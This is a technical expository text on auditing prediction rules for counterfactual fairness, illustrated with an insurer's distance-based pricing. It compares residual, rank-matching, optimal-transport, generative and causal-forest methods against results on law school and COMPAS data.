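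The second equation implies that whatever makes a man drive more makes a woman drive less. This may be true of some causes, odd as it looks. Small children, for example, could mean more school runs for mothers and fewer evenings out for fathers. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Ricardo Silva, a co-author of the original definition, describes the range of possibilities between the two extremes with one number, ρ, which is the correlation between people's features under A = 0 and their features under A = 1. For our customer, the usual formula for two correlated bell curves gives the following results.

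| Correlation ρ | Expected distance as a man (km) | Standard deviation (km) | Expected effect of her sex on her price (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 425 | 87 | 37.50 |
| 0 | 450 | 100 | 25 |
| −1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The data determine everything in this calculation except ρ. Silva warns that even experts misread an equation such as X = A + ε, which implies that a person keeps the same error term whatever the value of A. If each value of A had its own error term, no experiment could detect the difference. Silva cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who calls such assumptions metaphysical for this reason, but says even Dawid accepts that some questions require them.

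### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally cannot refute a structural equation, and they call the untestable parts of a causal model provisional conjectures. They distinguish three levels of assumptions, each stronger than the last.

At level 1, the modeller uses only features that the attribute does not affect. This requires knowing only which features come after the attribute in the causal order, but it may leave few features or none. In their study of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, Kusner and colleagues thought that race and sex influenced both undergraduate grades and entrance test scores, so they had no features left to use.

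Level 2 adds an unobserved variable, such as the law students' knowledge, that affects the recorded variables with some randomness. The prediction is then based on the likely values of that unobserved variable. The model treats knowledge as independent of race and sex.

Level 3 uses a deterministic model, in which each score is an effect of race and sex plus an error term. The modeller can calculate the error term exactly by subtraction, as in the toy model's X − 100A. The error terms may be correlated with one another, but they must be independent of race and sex.

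Stronger assumptions let the modeller extract more information from the record. Kusner and colleagues measured how well each approach predicted first-year law school grades.

| Inputs to the prediction | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Inferred knowledge (level 2) | 0.929 |
| Error terms (level 3) | 0.918 |

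Level 3 has a slightly smaller error than level 2, but this is no evidence that its equations are right. A model can predict grades well and still be wrong about what a student's test score would have been if she had been of another race.

### Invertibility and rank preservation

Error terms don't have to be additive for the record to determine them. It is enough that the mechanism is invertible: among people with the same attribute and confounders, each value of the background variable leads to a different value of the feature. Ma and colleagues show how far this goes for a single continuous feature that always rises, or always falls, as the background variable rises. Only two counterfactual values remain possible. With F₁ for the share of women who drive at most a given distance and F₀ for the same share among men, a woman who drives x kilometres would as a man drive either

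$$F_0^{-1}(F_1(x)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad F_0^{-1}(1 - F_1(x)).$$

The first value puts her at the same percentile among men as she has among women, and the second puts her at the mirror-image percentile. Our customer, at 500 kilometres, is at the 31st percentile for women. For men, the 31st percentile is 400 kilometres and the 69th is 500, the same two values as before. Ma and colleagues remark that the gap between the two values is negligible if the feature varies little among people with the same attribute and confounders. If the standard deviation were 10 kilometres instead of 100, the two values for a woman at the 31st percentile would be only 10 kilometres apart.

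Rank preservation assumes that, among people with the same confounders, each person keeps the same rank under either value of the attribute. This rules out the mirror image, in which the ranks are reversed. Wu and colleagues define the assumption for outcomes, but it applies to features in the same way. Earlier work assumed that each person's background variable stays the same when the treatment changes and that the outcome strictly rises or falls with that variable. Wu and colleagues prove that rank preservation is slightly weaker, because the background variable may change, for example by being cubed, as long as people stay in the same order.

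It is still a strong assumption. Suppose one woman drives 500 kilometres because she takes her children to school, and another drives 480 because she works as a sales representative. If neither would do the school run if she were a man, the second would then drive further than the first, reversing their order. Nobody can check how often this happens, because nobody can observe both orders.

Yes-or-no features cause a further problem. Suppose that 40% of women and 60% of men have a company car. The 60% of women without one all share the same rank, but only 40% of men lack one. Some of these women would therefore have had a company car as men, and their ranks don't show which. Wu and colleagues extend their assumption to tied values, but in effect this requires people who tie under one value of the attribute to tie under the other too, which is impossible in this example.

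### The link to demographic parity

Data can test at least one consequence of these assumptions. A predictor satisfies demographic parity if its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. As in the Berkeley example, every counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy it if there is no confounding or selection. Four equalities show why:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[\hat{Y} = y \mid A = 1] &= \Pr[\hat{Y}(1) = y \mid A = 1] \\
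&= \Pr[\hat{Y}(0) = y \mid A = 1] \\
&= \Pr[\hat{Y}(0) = y \mid A = 0] \\
&= \Pr[\hat{Y} = y \mid A = 0].
\end{aligned}$$

The first and last equalities hold by consistency. The second is counterfactual fairness, averaged over the records of everyone with A = 1. The third holds because, without confounding or selection, people with A = 1 would have received the same distribution of predictions under A = 0 as people who actually have A = 0. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* uses this result to turn a test of demographic parity into a test of counterfactual fairness. If the groups' predictions differ, either the predictor is counterfactually unfair or one of the other assumptions is false.

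The insurer's second rule charges by adjusted kilometres, X − 100A. If the adjusted distances varied more among women than among men, either the equation behind the rule would be wrong or the data would be confounded. Comparing the averages would be a weaker test, because an auditor who took the 100 from the difference between the group averages has made the adjusted averages equal by construction.

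Two conditions limit the result. If there are confounders, the third equality holds only among people with the same confounder values, so a fair predictor can still give the groups different predictions overall. Kusner and colleagues also require that the record determine the background variables U exactly. If the insurer must estimate U, its price depends on the estimate, which may be distributed differently among women and men even if U is not.

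Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, and acknowledge that Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) had shown this independently a few months earlier in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*. For the other direction, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the background variable, and define a new predictor that returns this variable unchanged. The new predictor meets the definition of counterfactual fairness because its output doesn't depend on the attribute.

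Silva objects that this construction mistakes a calculated number for a cause. Declaring a price to be a background variable doesn't determine how far a woman would have driven as a man. If the second of the two structural equations, the one with the mirror image, is true, the adjusted distances are 450 − V for women and 450 + V for men, so the insurer's second rule satisfies demographic parity. Our customer pays 400 euros under this rule, but as a man she would still drive 500 kilometres, with no adjustment, and would pay 450. The rule is therefore unfair to individuals even though the two groups' prices have identical distributions. Silva makes the same point with a general ρ and concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

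Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three algorithms based on Kusner and colleagues' levels with three simple benchmarks, on law school data and two other data sets. Two of the benchmarks did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of these rescales the scores so that each group has the same mean and spread, which is close to the rule that Silva uses as a counterexample. Rosenblatt and Witter's version of level 1 drops only the protected attribute, whereas the original drops every feature that the attribute affects. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the simple methods give individuals the right counterfactual predictions.

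Silva is right about the theorem, because the definition of counterfactual fairness takes the causal model as given. Rosenblatt and Witter explicitly consider a different situation, in which the analyst has only a predictor and may choose the causal model. Their result is a useful warning for auditing that an insurer free to choose the causal model can present any pricing rule that satisfies demographic parity as counterfactually fair.

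### When the assumptions are doubtful

An auditor who doubts an assumption can calculate how much the result depends on it. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) does this for hidden common causes. Suppose distance affects how many hours a person drives at night, and the auditor estimates this effect from the customer table. If some jobs involve both more driving and more night work, the auditor will overestimate the effect, and will therefore also overestimate how much a customer's night driving would change if the customer's sex were different.

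Kilbertus and colleagues keep the graph fixed and represent such a hidden cause as a correlation between the error terms of two features. The auditor sets a limit on the strength of this correlation, and the method finds the worst violation of counterfactual fairness possible within that limit. They offer a fast procedure for confounding between two variables. For more variables, they offer a search that uses automatic differentiation, which computes how a program's output responds to small changes in its inputs. The auditor can't tell from the data which strength is realistic, so they have to justify the limit on other grounds.

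A more cautious option is to estimate bounds on the effect. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* samples many sets of structural equations that fit both the data and the graph, rather than choosing one, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting effects. In a simulation with 50,000 people, these intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

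The paper then applies the method to the COMPAS risk scores. It reduces every variable to two values: a high score is above 5 out of 10, and a long record is more than two prior offences. It uses an algorithm to propose the causal graph from the data and rules out implausible arrows, such as one from prior offences to race. The method then draws 4,000 samples for each protected attribute, after discarding the first 2,000. The table shows the effect of changing sex or age on the probability of a high score, for people with a given record.

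| Change | Prior offences | Current charge | 95% interval (percentage points) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | Two or fewer | Misdemeanour | 7.9 to 47.4 | 39.4 |
| Woman to man | Two or fewer | Felony | −6.3 to 31.0 | 37.2 |
| Woman to man | More than two | Misdemeanour | −35.6 to 6.6 | 42.1 |
| Woman to man | More than two | Felony | −40.8 to −2.0 | 38.8 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | More than two | Misdemeanour | 2.9 to 36.7 | 33.8 |
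| Under 30 to over 30 | More than two | Felony | 1.2 to 25.4 | 24.2 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, so the data and the graph suggest at least the direction of those effects, but their size is very uncertain. For a woman with a short record and a misdemeanour charge, being a man could raise the probability of a high score by anywhere from 8 to 47 percentage points. For people under 30 with two or fewer prior offences, the sampling did not produce a stable result.

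The estimated effect of race is exactly zero because the algorithm found no causal path from race to the score, and any set of equations that fits that graph gives zero. The whole racial gap therefore counts as spurious, with an interval of 23.5 to 27.7 points. The paper argues that this gap is still unfair, because a scoring algorithm could infer something like a postcode and use it against Black defendants.

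*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* treats the graph as uncertain. It draws repeated random samples from the data, runs a graph-finding algorithm on each and collects every graph consistent with the algorithm's output. For each graph, it fits a set of equations, computes everyone's counterfactual features and counts how many predictions change. The auditor only has to supply restrictions such as "race comes before prior offences", rather than a full graph.

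These restrictions can determine the estimate. One test used 1,000 artificial records with two features to estimate how many people with a negative prediction would get a positive one if A changed from 0 to 1. For a logistic regression, a simple classifier, the average across graphs was 21% without any restrictions (interval 0% to 60%). Requiring A to come before both features raised it to 58% (interval 50% to 67%). Prohibiting an arrow from A to the first feature instead lowered it to 0.4%, so an auditor who imposed that restriction would have found almost no unfairness in the same records.

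Without restrictions, the method found 1,061 possible graphs for the COMPAS data. Requiring race, age and sex to come before the other variables reduced this to 352. The researchers trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. Of the people predicted not to reoffend, 27% to 42%, depending on the classifier, would have been predicted to reoffend if their race had been changed from white to Black.

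This is hard to reconcile with the zero effect of race in the 2025 study. That study audits the official scores and the 2026 study audits newly trained classifiers, but they also make different assumptions. The 2025 graph has no path from race to the score and allows hidden common causes. The 2026 method allows race to affect prior offences but assumes no hidden variables and linear equations throughout. Its interval for the classifier with the 42% figure runs only from 41.7% to 42.3% because it reflects uncertainty about the graph but not about those two assumptions.

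## Building each person's counterfactual features

The direct way to estimate an individual effect is to build the record that a person would have had with the other value of the attribute, run the prediction rule on both records, and subtract one prediction from the other. The hard part is building the second record. Different methods can give different effects for the same person because they make different assumptions about what stays the same when the attribute changes.

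### Subtracting two predictions

The calculation needs the prediction rule f, a table of people's records and a method for constructing counterfactual features. It returns one estimated effect per person, in four steps:

1. List the features that the attribute affects, directly or through other features. Leave out any that the auditor has decided to hold fixed, such as the choice of department at Berkeley.
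2. For each person, construct the values that the listed features would have under the other attribute value. Copy everything else from the record.
3. Run f on the person's own record and on the constructed one.
4. Subtract the prediction under A = 0 from the prediction under A = 1.

With x̂ for the constructed features, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i, 1) - f(\hat{x}_i, 0) & \text{if } a_i = 1, \\ f(\hat{x}_i, 1) - f(x_i, 0) & \text{if } a_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

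When a method gives many possible counterfactual records for one person, the auditor runs f on each of them and averages the differences. Averaging the features first can give the wrong answer. Suppose our customer would drive either 300 or 500 kilometres as a man, with equal probability. The insurer in an earlier example refused cover if the predicted cost was above 425 euros. At the average of 400 kilometres, her predicted cost would be 400 euros, so the insurer would cover her. But at 500 kilometres it would be 450 euros, so as a man she would have a 50% chance of refusal.

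The same rule f must be applied to the original and the counterfactual features. Kusner and colleagues fitted models to both the original and the counterfactual data in their law school test, so their comparison reflects changes in the model as well as in the students' features. Someone auditing a model already in use has no reason to refit it.

### Keeping the residual

The simplest construction is the one behind the toy model. It assumes that a feature equals an average for the person's group plus an error term that the attribute doesn't affect. Write m(a) for the average of the feature among people with attribute value a and the same confounders. If a person has the attribute value a and the recorded feature x, her feature under the other value a′ is

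$$\hat{x} = m(a') + \big[x - m(a)\big].$$

The part in square brackets is her residual, the amount by which she differs from her group's average. Kusner and colleagues used such residuals (the error terms of their level 3) as inputs to a fair predictor. An auditor instead adds them to the other group's average.

If there are several features, the auditor works through them in causal order and uses the counterfactual values of earlier features to compute later ones. Suppose a customer's hours of night driving equal 0.02 times the distance driven in kilometres plus an error term, for both sexes. Our customer drives 500 kilometres and spends 14 hours driving at night, so her error term is 14 − 0.02 × 500 = 4. As a man she would drive 400 kilometres, and therefore 0.02 × 400 + 4 = 12 hours at night. If the insurer also charged 10 euros per hour of night driving, her price would be 590 euros and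 her counterfactual price 520 euros, an effect of 70 euros. An auditor who left her night driving at 14 hours would find an effect of only 50 euros.

This construction can produce impossible values. For example, a woman who drives 60 kilometres would drive −40 as a man. The construction also assumes that the errors have the same spread in both groups, which the data may contradict.

### Matching ranks

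Rank matching puts a woman at the same percentile among men as she has among women, instead of at the same distance from the average. The two methods agree when the groups' distributions have the same shape and spread. The distributions in the previous section did, so both methods gave our customer 400 kilometres as a man.

They differ on the following small data set. Five women drive 450, 500, 550, 600 and 650 kilometres, and five men drive 250, 350, 450, 550 and 650. The averages are still 550 and 450, but the men's distances are twice as spread out. The insurer charges 200 euros plus half a euro per kilometre, and there are no confounders.

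| Woman's distance (km) | As a man, by residual (km) | As a man, by rank (km) | Effect by residual (euros) | Effect by rank (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 350 | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| 500 | 400 | 350 | 50 | 75 |
| 550 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| 600 | 500 | 550 | 50 | 25 |
| 650 | 550 | 650 | 50 | 0 |

Our customer, in the second row, drives 50 kilometres less than the average woman. The residual method makes her a man who drives 50 kilometres less than the average man. Rank matching makes her the man with the second-shortest distance, who drives 100 kilometres less than average. For bell curves, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, give the rank-matching formula, which for a woman with feature x is

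$$\hat{x} = \mu_0 + \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}(x - \mu_1),$$

where μ and σ are each group's average and standard deviation. The residual method sets the ratio σ₀/σ₁ to 1. Here it is 2, and the formula gives the same distances as the table. The two methods therefore agree for the average woman and move further apart the more unusual a woman's distance is.

Both columns of effects average 50 euros only because the price rises in a straight line with distance. Suppose the insurer adds a 50-euro surcharge for anyone who drives more than 600 kilometres. The woman who drives 650 pays it. Under the residual method, she would avoid it as a man, so her effect becomes 100 euros and the women's average effect rises to 60. Under the rank method, she would still pay it, and the average stays at 50.

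If each row stood for a thousand customers, the data would be enough to rule out the residual method. Without confounding, the women's counterfactual distances should have the same distribution as the actual men's distances, which range from 250 to 650 kilometres, but the residual method gives a range of 350 to 550. Rank matching always reproduces the men's distribution, but so does the mirror-image solution from the previous section. That solution matches our customer to the man with the second-longest distance, so she would drive 550 kilometres as a man, and being a woman would reduce her price by 25 euros. Choosing an effect of 75 euros over one of −25 depends entirely on the assumption that people keep their rank.

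The usual way to match ranks is to estimate a person's percentile first and then find the same percentile in the other group. Wu and colleagues, whose rank preservation assumption the previous section described, do both at once. Applied to the distance x of one woman, their method finds the value t that minimises

$$E\big[\,|X(0) - t|\,\big] + t \cdot E\big[\operatorname{sign}(X(1) - x)\big],$$

with both averages taken over people with the same confounders. If F₁ and F₀ are the shares of women and men who drive at most a given distance, the first term has the slope 2F₀(t) − 1 and the second has the slope 1 − 2F₁(x). They cancel when F₀(t) = F₁(x), so the minimum is at the man's distance with the same rank. In practice the method gives more weight to people whose confounders are close to hers, and corrects for how common each treatment is among them.

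Wu and colleagues tested rank matching on 10,000 simulated people with two possible treatments and both outcomes known. With 20 confounders, the typical error in the individual effects was about 2.5, against 3.0 for the best of 12 competitors, an earlier quantile method. With 40 confounders, the errors were 3.7 and 4.1. The simulation favours rank matching because the random part of each person's outcome under one treatment was a fixed multiple of the random part under the other, so people with the same confounders kept their rank. Several competitors also estimate only the average effect for people with the same confounders, so they could not have recovered how each person's effect differs from that average. On partly simulated data about 747 infants, the advantage disappeared for new cases, with an error of 1.50 against 1.48 for the best competitor.

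### Several features and optimal transport

With several features, a person has a rank on each, and these ranks depend on one another. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, match them in causal order. In their example sex affects education, and both affect salary. A woman with more education than 60% of women gets the education level that exceeds 60% of men's. Her salary comes next, but its rank is among women with her own level of education, and her counterfactual salary has the same rank among men with her counterfactual level:

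$$\hat{x}_1 = F_{1|A=0}^{-1}\big(F_{1|A=1}(x_1)\big), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = F_{2|A=0,\,\hat{x}_1}^{-1}\big(F_{2|A=1,\,x_1}(x_2)\big).$$

Ranking a woman's salary among all women would mix up her level of education with how well she is paid for that level. For example, a female graduate might earn more than most women but less than most female graduates. Her counterfactual salary as a man should then be lower than most male graduates' salaries.

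Plečko and Meinshausen assume that nothing causes the protected attribute and that there is no hidden confounding. They estimate the ranks with random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. They wanted to adapt training data so that any model trained on it would be fair, and the adapted records are also the counterfactual records an auditor needs.

Optimal transport is a more general way to match two groups. It turns one group's distribution into the other's while changing people's features as little as possible overall, usually measured by squared distance. With a single feature, this means matching people by rank. With several, it changes all the features together and ignores which ones cause which. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) shows that the result agrees with a structural causal model under specific assumptions. Without those assumptions, there is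 no reason to expect that changing a person's sex would change her features as little as possible.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues combine transport with a causal graph by moving one feature at a time, in causal order. To move the second feature, they give most weight to people in the person's own group whose first feature is close to the person's actual value, and to people in the other group whose first feature is close to the person's counterfactual value. Features with more causes have fewer close matches, so their estimates are less reliable.

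A simulated example shows how much the order matters. It uses a person from the group A = 0 who has two features and a score of 18.24%.

| Change, in percentage points | If the first feature causes the second | If the second causes the first |
|---|---|---|
| Change the attribute only | −10.66 | −10.66 |
| Then change the feature that comes first in causal order | +15.63 | +14.51 |
| Then change the other feature | +38.18 | +34.24 |
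| Total individual effect | +43.15 | +38.09 |

Reversing the arrow between the two features changes the effect by five percentage points. Leaving the features unchanged would be much worse, because the effect would appear to be −10.66 points, which has the wrong sign. Transport that ignores causal order gives this person a counterfactual score of 56.5%, close to the 56.34% in the right-hand column.

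The researchers also compared three constructions on real law school records: transport in causal order, transport without it, and Plečko and Meinshausen's method. The average effects for Black students differed by only about one percentage point, but this is little evidence that the effects for individual students were similar. Each method turns the distribution of Black students' features into roughly that of white students, so the average counterfactual prediction is roughly the same regardless of how those features are assigned to individual Black students.

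### Sampling the background variables

Residuals and ranks work when the record determines a person's background variables. If it only makes some values more likely than others, the auditor can draw many values from the probability distribution the record implies, compute the counterfactual features for each draw, and average the differences in prediction. In the law school study, Kusner and colleagues modelled grades before law school as a weighted sum of knowledge, race and sex, plus noise, and test scores as counts whose average depends on the same three variables. They then used the program Stan to infer the distribution of each student's knowledge from the recorded scores. This inference assumes that the equations are correct and that knowledge is independent of race and sex.

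The auditor must decide what to do with the noise. Suppose that distance is

X = 450 + 100A + U + e,

where U is a lasting need to drive, with a standard deviation of 80 kilometres, and e is chance variation, with a standard deviation of 60. Both are bell curves around zero. Our customer drives 500 kilometres, 50 less than the average woman. The lasting part accounts for 80² / (80² + 60²) = 64% of the variance, so the best estimate of her U is 0.64 × (−50) = −32. If chance variation would have turned out differently had she been a man, her expected distance as a man is 450 − 32 = 418 kilometres and her expected price is 409 euros.

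With her sex changed and new noise drawn, her price is 409 euros, 41 euros less than the 450 euros on her file. But drawing new noise without changing her sex would raise her expected distance to 518 kilometres and her price to 459 euros. To isolate the effect of sex, the auditor should draw new noise for both her actual and her changed sex, which gives a difference of 459 − 409 = 50 euros. Kusner and colleagues do this in their test, sampling records for each student with both the actual and the changed race or sex.

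Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, also draw new noise. Their example of noise is a distracting neighbour, who affects a student's homework but doesn't reflect anything lasting about the student. They prove that, with new noise, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same value of the background variable. They can therefore correct an existing model without building any features. The method ranks a person's prediction among those for people with the same attribute and background variable, then replaces it with a weighted average of the predictions at that rank in each group. It assumes that the background variable can be calculated from the person's record and that the auditor knows how to do so.

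They tested the method on simulated data in which the background variable raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other, so matching ranks across whole groups pairs people with opposite backgrounds. A correction based on whole-group matching left 25% of the original model's unfairness, while their method left none to two decimal places. Their method's prediction errors were larger, at about 101 times those of the original model, compared with 85 times for the whole-group correction. These multiples are high because the original model's predictions were almost perfect.

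On real law school data, the result depended on how students' ability was estimated. The correction left 0.9% of the original unfairness with the structural model of Kusner and colleagues, and 20% with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few hidden variables. Both figures were calculated as if the estimated ability were the true ability. Ma and colleagues warn that hidden variables inferred by such networks can still be correlated with the protected attribute, in which case the comparison no longer holds ability constant.

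Even with a correct background variable, the method needs a lot of data because it has to compare people with nearly the same value of that variable. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the bound they guarantee takes about eight times as many records. Under their conditions, no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate.

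### Features with categories

For a yes-or-no feature, ranks can give the probability of a counterfactual value but not the value itself. In the previous section's example, 40% of women and 60% of men had a company car. If every woman with a car would also have had one as a man, 20% of women have no car but would have had one as men. Since 60% of women have no car, a woman without one would have had one as a man with probability 20/60, or one third. An auditor can run the prediction rule for her with and without the car, then weight the results by one third and two thirds.

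For features with more than two categories, Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, choose a model based on whether the categories have an order. For an ordered feature, such as a credit risk tier, they assume a hidden score with cut-offs between the tiers and a random deviation for each person. For an unordered one, such as the type of loan, they give each category its own random term and assign the category with the highest total. In both cases, they keep each person's deviation or random terms fixed when the causes change.

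Both versions can fit the same data equally well and still give different counterfactuals. Sinnott and colleagues ran tests on simulated loan decisions, with 500 records and ten runs. They measured error as the gap between the true and estimated category probabilities, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

| Treatment of an ordered risk tier | Error in the fitted equation | Error in the counterfactuals |
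|---|---|---|
| As ordered | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| As unordered | 0.039 | 0.275 |

The wrong choice made the counterfactual error almost nine times as large, although the equation fitted nearly as well. In another simulation, the fit kept improving as the number of records increased from 100 to 1,000, but the counterfactual error levelled off at 0.21 to 0.24. On real census records, the version that ignores order fitted slightly better than the ordered version, and their counterfactuals differed by 0.38 on the same scale.

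Treating ordered categories as unordered can be more accurate. When the simulated categories arose in stages, each depending on passing the one before, the unordered version had about half the error of the ordered one (0.067 against 0.139). Levels of education arguably arise this way, since a student has to finish school before starting university.

### Generative networks

Neural networks can learn to turn one person's features into another's without hand-written equations. Ma and colleagues train two networks against each other, a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes a woman's confounders, sex and mediators and produces two sets of mediators, one for her as a woman and one for her as a man. It is trained to bring the first set close to her recorded mediators. The discriminator compares her recorded mediators with the generated ones and estimates which set is real. As it improves,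 the generator has to produce mediators that are harder to distinguish from those of actual men with the same confounders.

This method's guarantee relies on the previous section's assumptions, including a single continuous mediator that always rises or always falls with its background variable. The discriminator cannot detect a mirror-image solution, because the generated men would look just as realistic. Ma and colleagues therefore train ten pairs of networks and use the pair that makes the predictor look most unfair. This is a sensible precaution, but ten runs are not guaranteed to find both solutions.

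The next step is to train a predictor with a penalty for the average squared difference between its factual and counterfactual predictions. In a test on 101,570 simulated law school records with known counterfactuals, this predictor had the best combined score for accuracy and fairness, up to about 30% above the competing methods.

*The Causal Round Trip* (Wu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Running the model in reverse turns a recorded value into noise, which serves as the background variable. Running it forwards again with a changed cause gives the counterfactual. The usual way of reversing the steps is approximate, so the round trip doesn't return exactly the recorded value even if nothing changes. In an audit, this error would look like an effect of the attribute on people it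 doesn't affect. The paper instead uses a sampling method that can be reversed exactly.

The remaining error has two parts. Reconstruction error occurs when the round trip doesn't return the recorded value. Latent invariance error occurs when the model would assign a person different background noise depending on which version of her record it started from. Exact reversal removes only reconstruction error, and the tests with known effects show how much latent invariance error can matter.

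| Method | Typical error in individual effects |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model with exact reversal | 1,072 |
| Additive errors, estimated with a random forest | 1,533 |
| Diffusion model with approximate reversal | 2,086 |
| Normalising flow | 442,230 |

A normalising flow is a network built entirely from reversible steps, so it has no reconstruction error. In all five runs it fit the data well, yet its estimates of individual effects were useless. Many reversible functions reproduce the same data, and training to fit the data does not favour the one that matches the true causes. The diffusion model was also trained on a second task, predicting the variable directly from its causes. In another simulation, with a true average effect of 202, the full model's estimate was off by 12. The error rose to 18 with approximate reversal and to 65 without the second task, so the second task mattered more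 than the exact reversal for which the method is named.

On partly simulated data from a US job training programme, the model's error in estimating individual effects was 538 dollars. The true average effect ranged from about 2,100 to 2,500 dollars, depending on level of education. A causal forest, which uses many decision trees to estimate how an effect varies with people's features, had an error of 564 dollars. Each error varied by 60 dollars or more between runs, so the difference between the two methods is too small to be meaningful.

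*The Causal Round Trip* also uses the model for a fairness audit, which compares people's actual outcomes with the outcomes they would have had with a different attribute value. The average gap is −1,678 for the attribute "black" and +1,862 for "hisp" (Hispanic). These gaps estimate an effect on the outcome, not on a prediction. Nobody knows the true gaps, so the audit demonstrates a use of the model but doesn't test its accuracy.

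### Which errors matter most

An error in a counterfactual feature matters only as far as it changes the prediction. If δⱼ is the error in feature j and the rule is smooth, the error in the estimated effect has a size of about

$$\Big|\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\delta_j\Big|.$$

At half a euro per kilometre, an error of 50 kilometres in our customer's counterfactual distance changes her estimated effect by 25 euros. An error in a feature that the rule barely uses hardly changes the estimate. Ma and colleagues bound the unfairness their method can miss in the same way, by multiplying the error in the mediators by the predictor's greatest sensitivity to them.

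Errors early in the causal order do more damage because they pass to every feature downstream. If the insurer also charges 10 euros per hour of night driving, the same 50-kilometre error leads to an error of one hour of night driving, and the total error rises from 25 to 35 euros. In Sinnott and colleagues' loan simulation, the type of loan depended on the risk tier. Treating the tier as unordered more than doubled the error in the loan type's counterfactuals, although the equation for the loan type was the same. Errors in an early feature can therefore affect the prediction even if the prediction rule doesn't use that feature.

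Errors that everyone shares are worse than errors that vary at random. If the auditor misjudges individual distances by up to 20 kilometres in either direction, individual effects are off by up to 10 euros, but the average is still right if the price is linear. If the auditor assumes that sex adds 100 kilometres when it adds 80, every effect is 10 euros too high, and adding more customers to the data won't correct the error. A wrong arrow, causal order or assumption about ranks causes shared errors. *CAFE* (2026) presents a fast method for predicting counterfactuals, which had the lowest error of the methods compared on six of seven simulated data sets. In those data sets, however, the causal graph and each person's counterfactual could be determined from the data and the assumed type of equation. The paper lists wrong arrows, orders and equations as sources of error in the method's predictions.

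The effect is the difference between two prices, so a small percentage error in one price can be a large percentage error in the effect. Our customer's counterfactual price is 400 euros, so an error of 5% is 20 euros, which is 40% of her 50-euro effect. For yes-or-no decisions, whether an error matters depends on how close her price is to the limit. If the insurer refuses cover above 425 euros, an error of 20 euros makes no difference at 400 but can reverse the decision at 420.

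An auditor can measure this sensitivity by perturbing the inferred background variables and recalculating the effects. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), which concerns models that predict a set of likely answers, similarly tests its method first with counterfactuals from the true equations and then with noise added to the background variables. The auditor can also repeat the calculation with residuals, ranks and different causal orders. In the small data set, residuals and ranks both give an effect of 50 euros for the woman who drives 550 kilometres. For the woman who drives 650, residuals give 50 euros and ranks give zero, so her estimated effect depends on an assumption that the auditor has to defend.

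## Estimating the effect with causal forests

A causal forest sorts people into groups with similar features and, within each group, compares those with A = 1 to those with A = 0. It doesn't build counterfactual records, so an auditor doesn't have to choose between residuals and ranks. Statisticians developed the method for treatments such as drugs. Boonen and colleagues use it to measure counterfactual fairness, with sex as the treatment and the predicted premium as the outcome. But sex can affect the features, so comparing women and men with similar features is not the same as changing one person's sex.

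### How a causal tree chooses its groups

A forest consists of many decision trees. A decision tree splits people by one feature at a time, for instance into city and country residents, until it reaches small groups called leaves. An ordinary tree chooses splits that separate people with high outcomes from people with low ones. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, instead choose splits that separate people whom the treatment affects strongly from those it affects weakly. The estimated effect in a leaf is the average outcome of its treated people minus that of its untreated people.

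Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, give a score for splitting n people into groups of n₁ and n₂ with estimated effects τ̂₁ and τ̂₂:

$$\Delta = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n^2}\,(\hat\tau_1 - \hat\tau_2)^2.$$

Suppose an insurer has data on 400 customers and wants to know how much a safe-driving course reduces the cost of claims.

| Possible split | Group sizes | Estimated savings (euros) | Score |
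|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 or older | 200 and 200 | 80 and 20 | 900 |
| City or country | 200 and 200 | 52 and 48 | 4 |
| Sports car or other car | 20 and 380 | 140 and 45 | 429 |

The tree splits by age. It doesn't split by residence, because the course saves about the same in the city and the country. An ordinary tree would split by residence if city customers cost the insurer far more than country customers. The course's effect on sports car drivers differs most from its effect on everyone else, but there are so few of them that this split scores lower than the one by age. In practice, the software uses a faster approximation of this score, because re-estimating the effects for every possible split would take too long.

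### Honest splitting

A tree that searches through hundreds of possible splits will find groups whose estimated effects differ by chance. Suppose the driving course has no effect, but the best split produces two groups whose estimated effects differ by 30 euros. If the tree then uses the same customers to estimate the effect in each leaf, its estimates will still differ by 30 euros.

Wager and Athey prevent this with a rule they call honesty. Within one tree, a person's outcome may help to choose the splits or to estimate the effects in the leaves, but not both. Their main version works as follows:

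1. Draw a random subsample of the data and divide it into two halves.
2. Use the outcomes in one half to choose the splits.
3. Sort the other half into the resulting leaves and estimate the effects from their outcomes alone.

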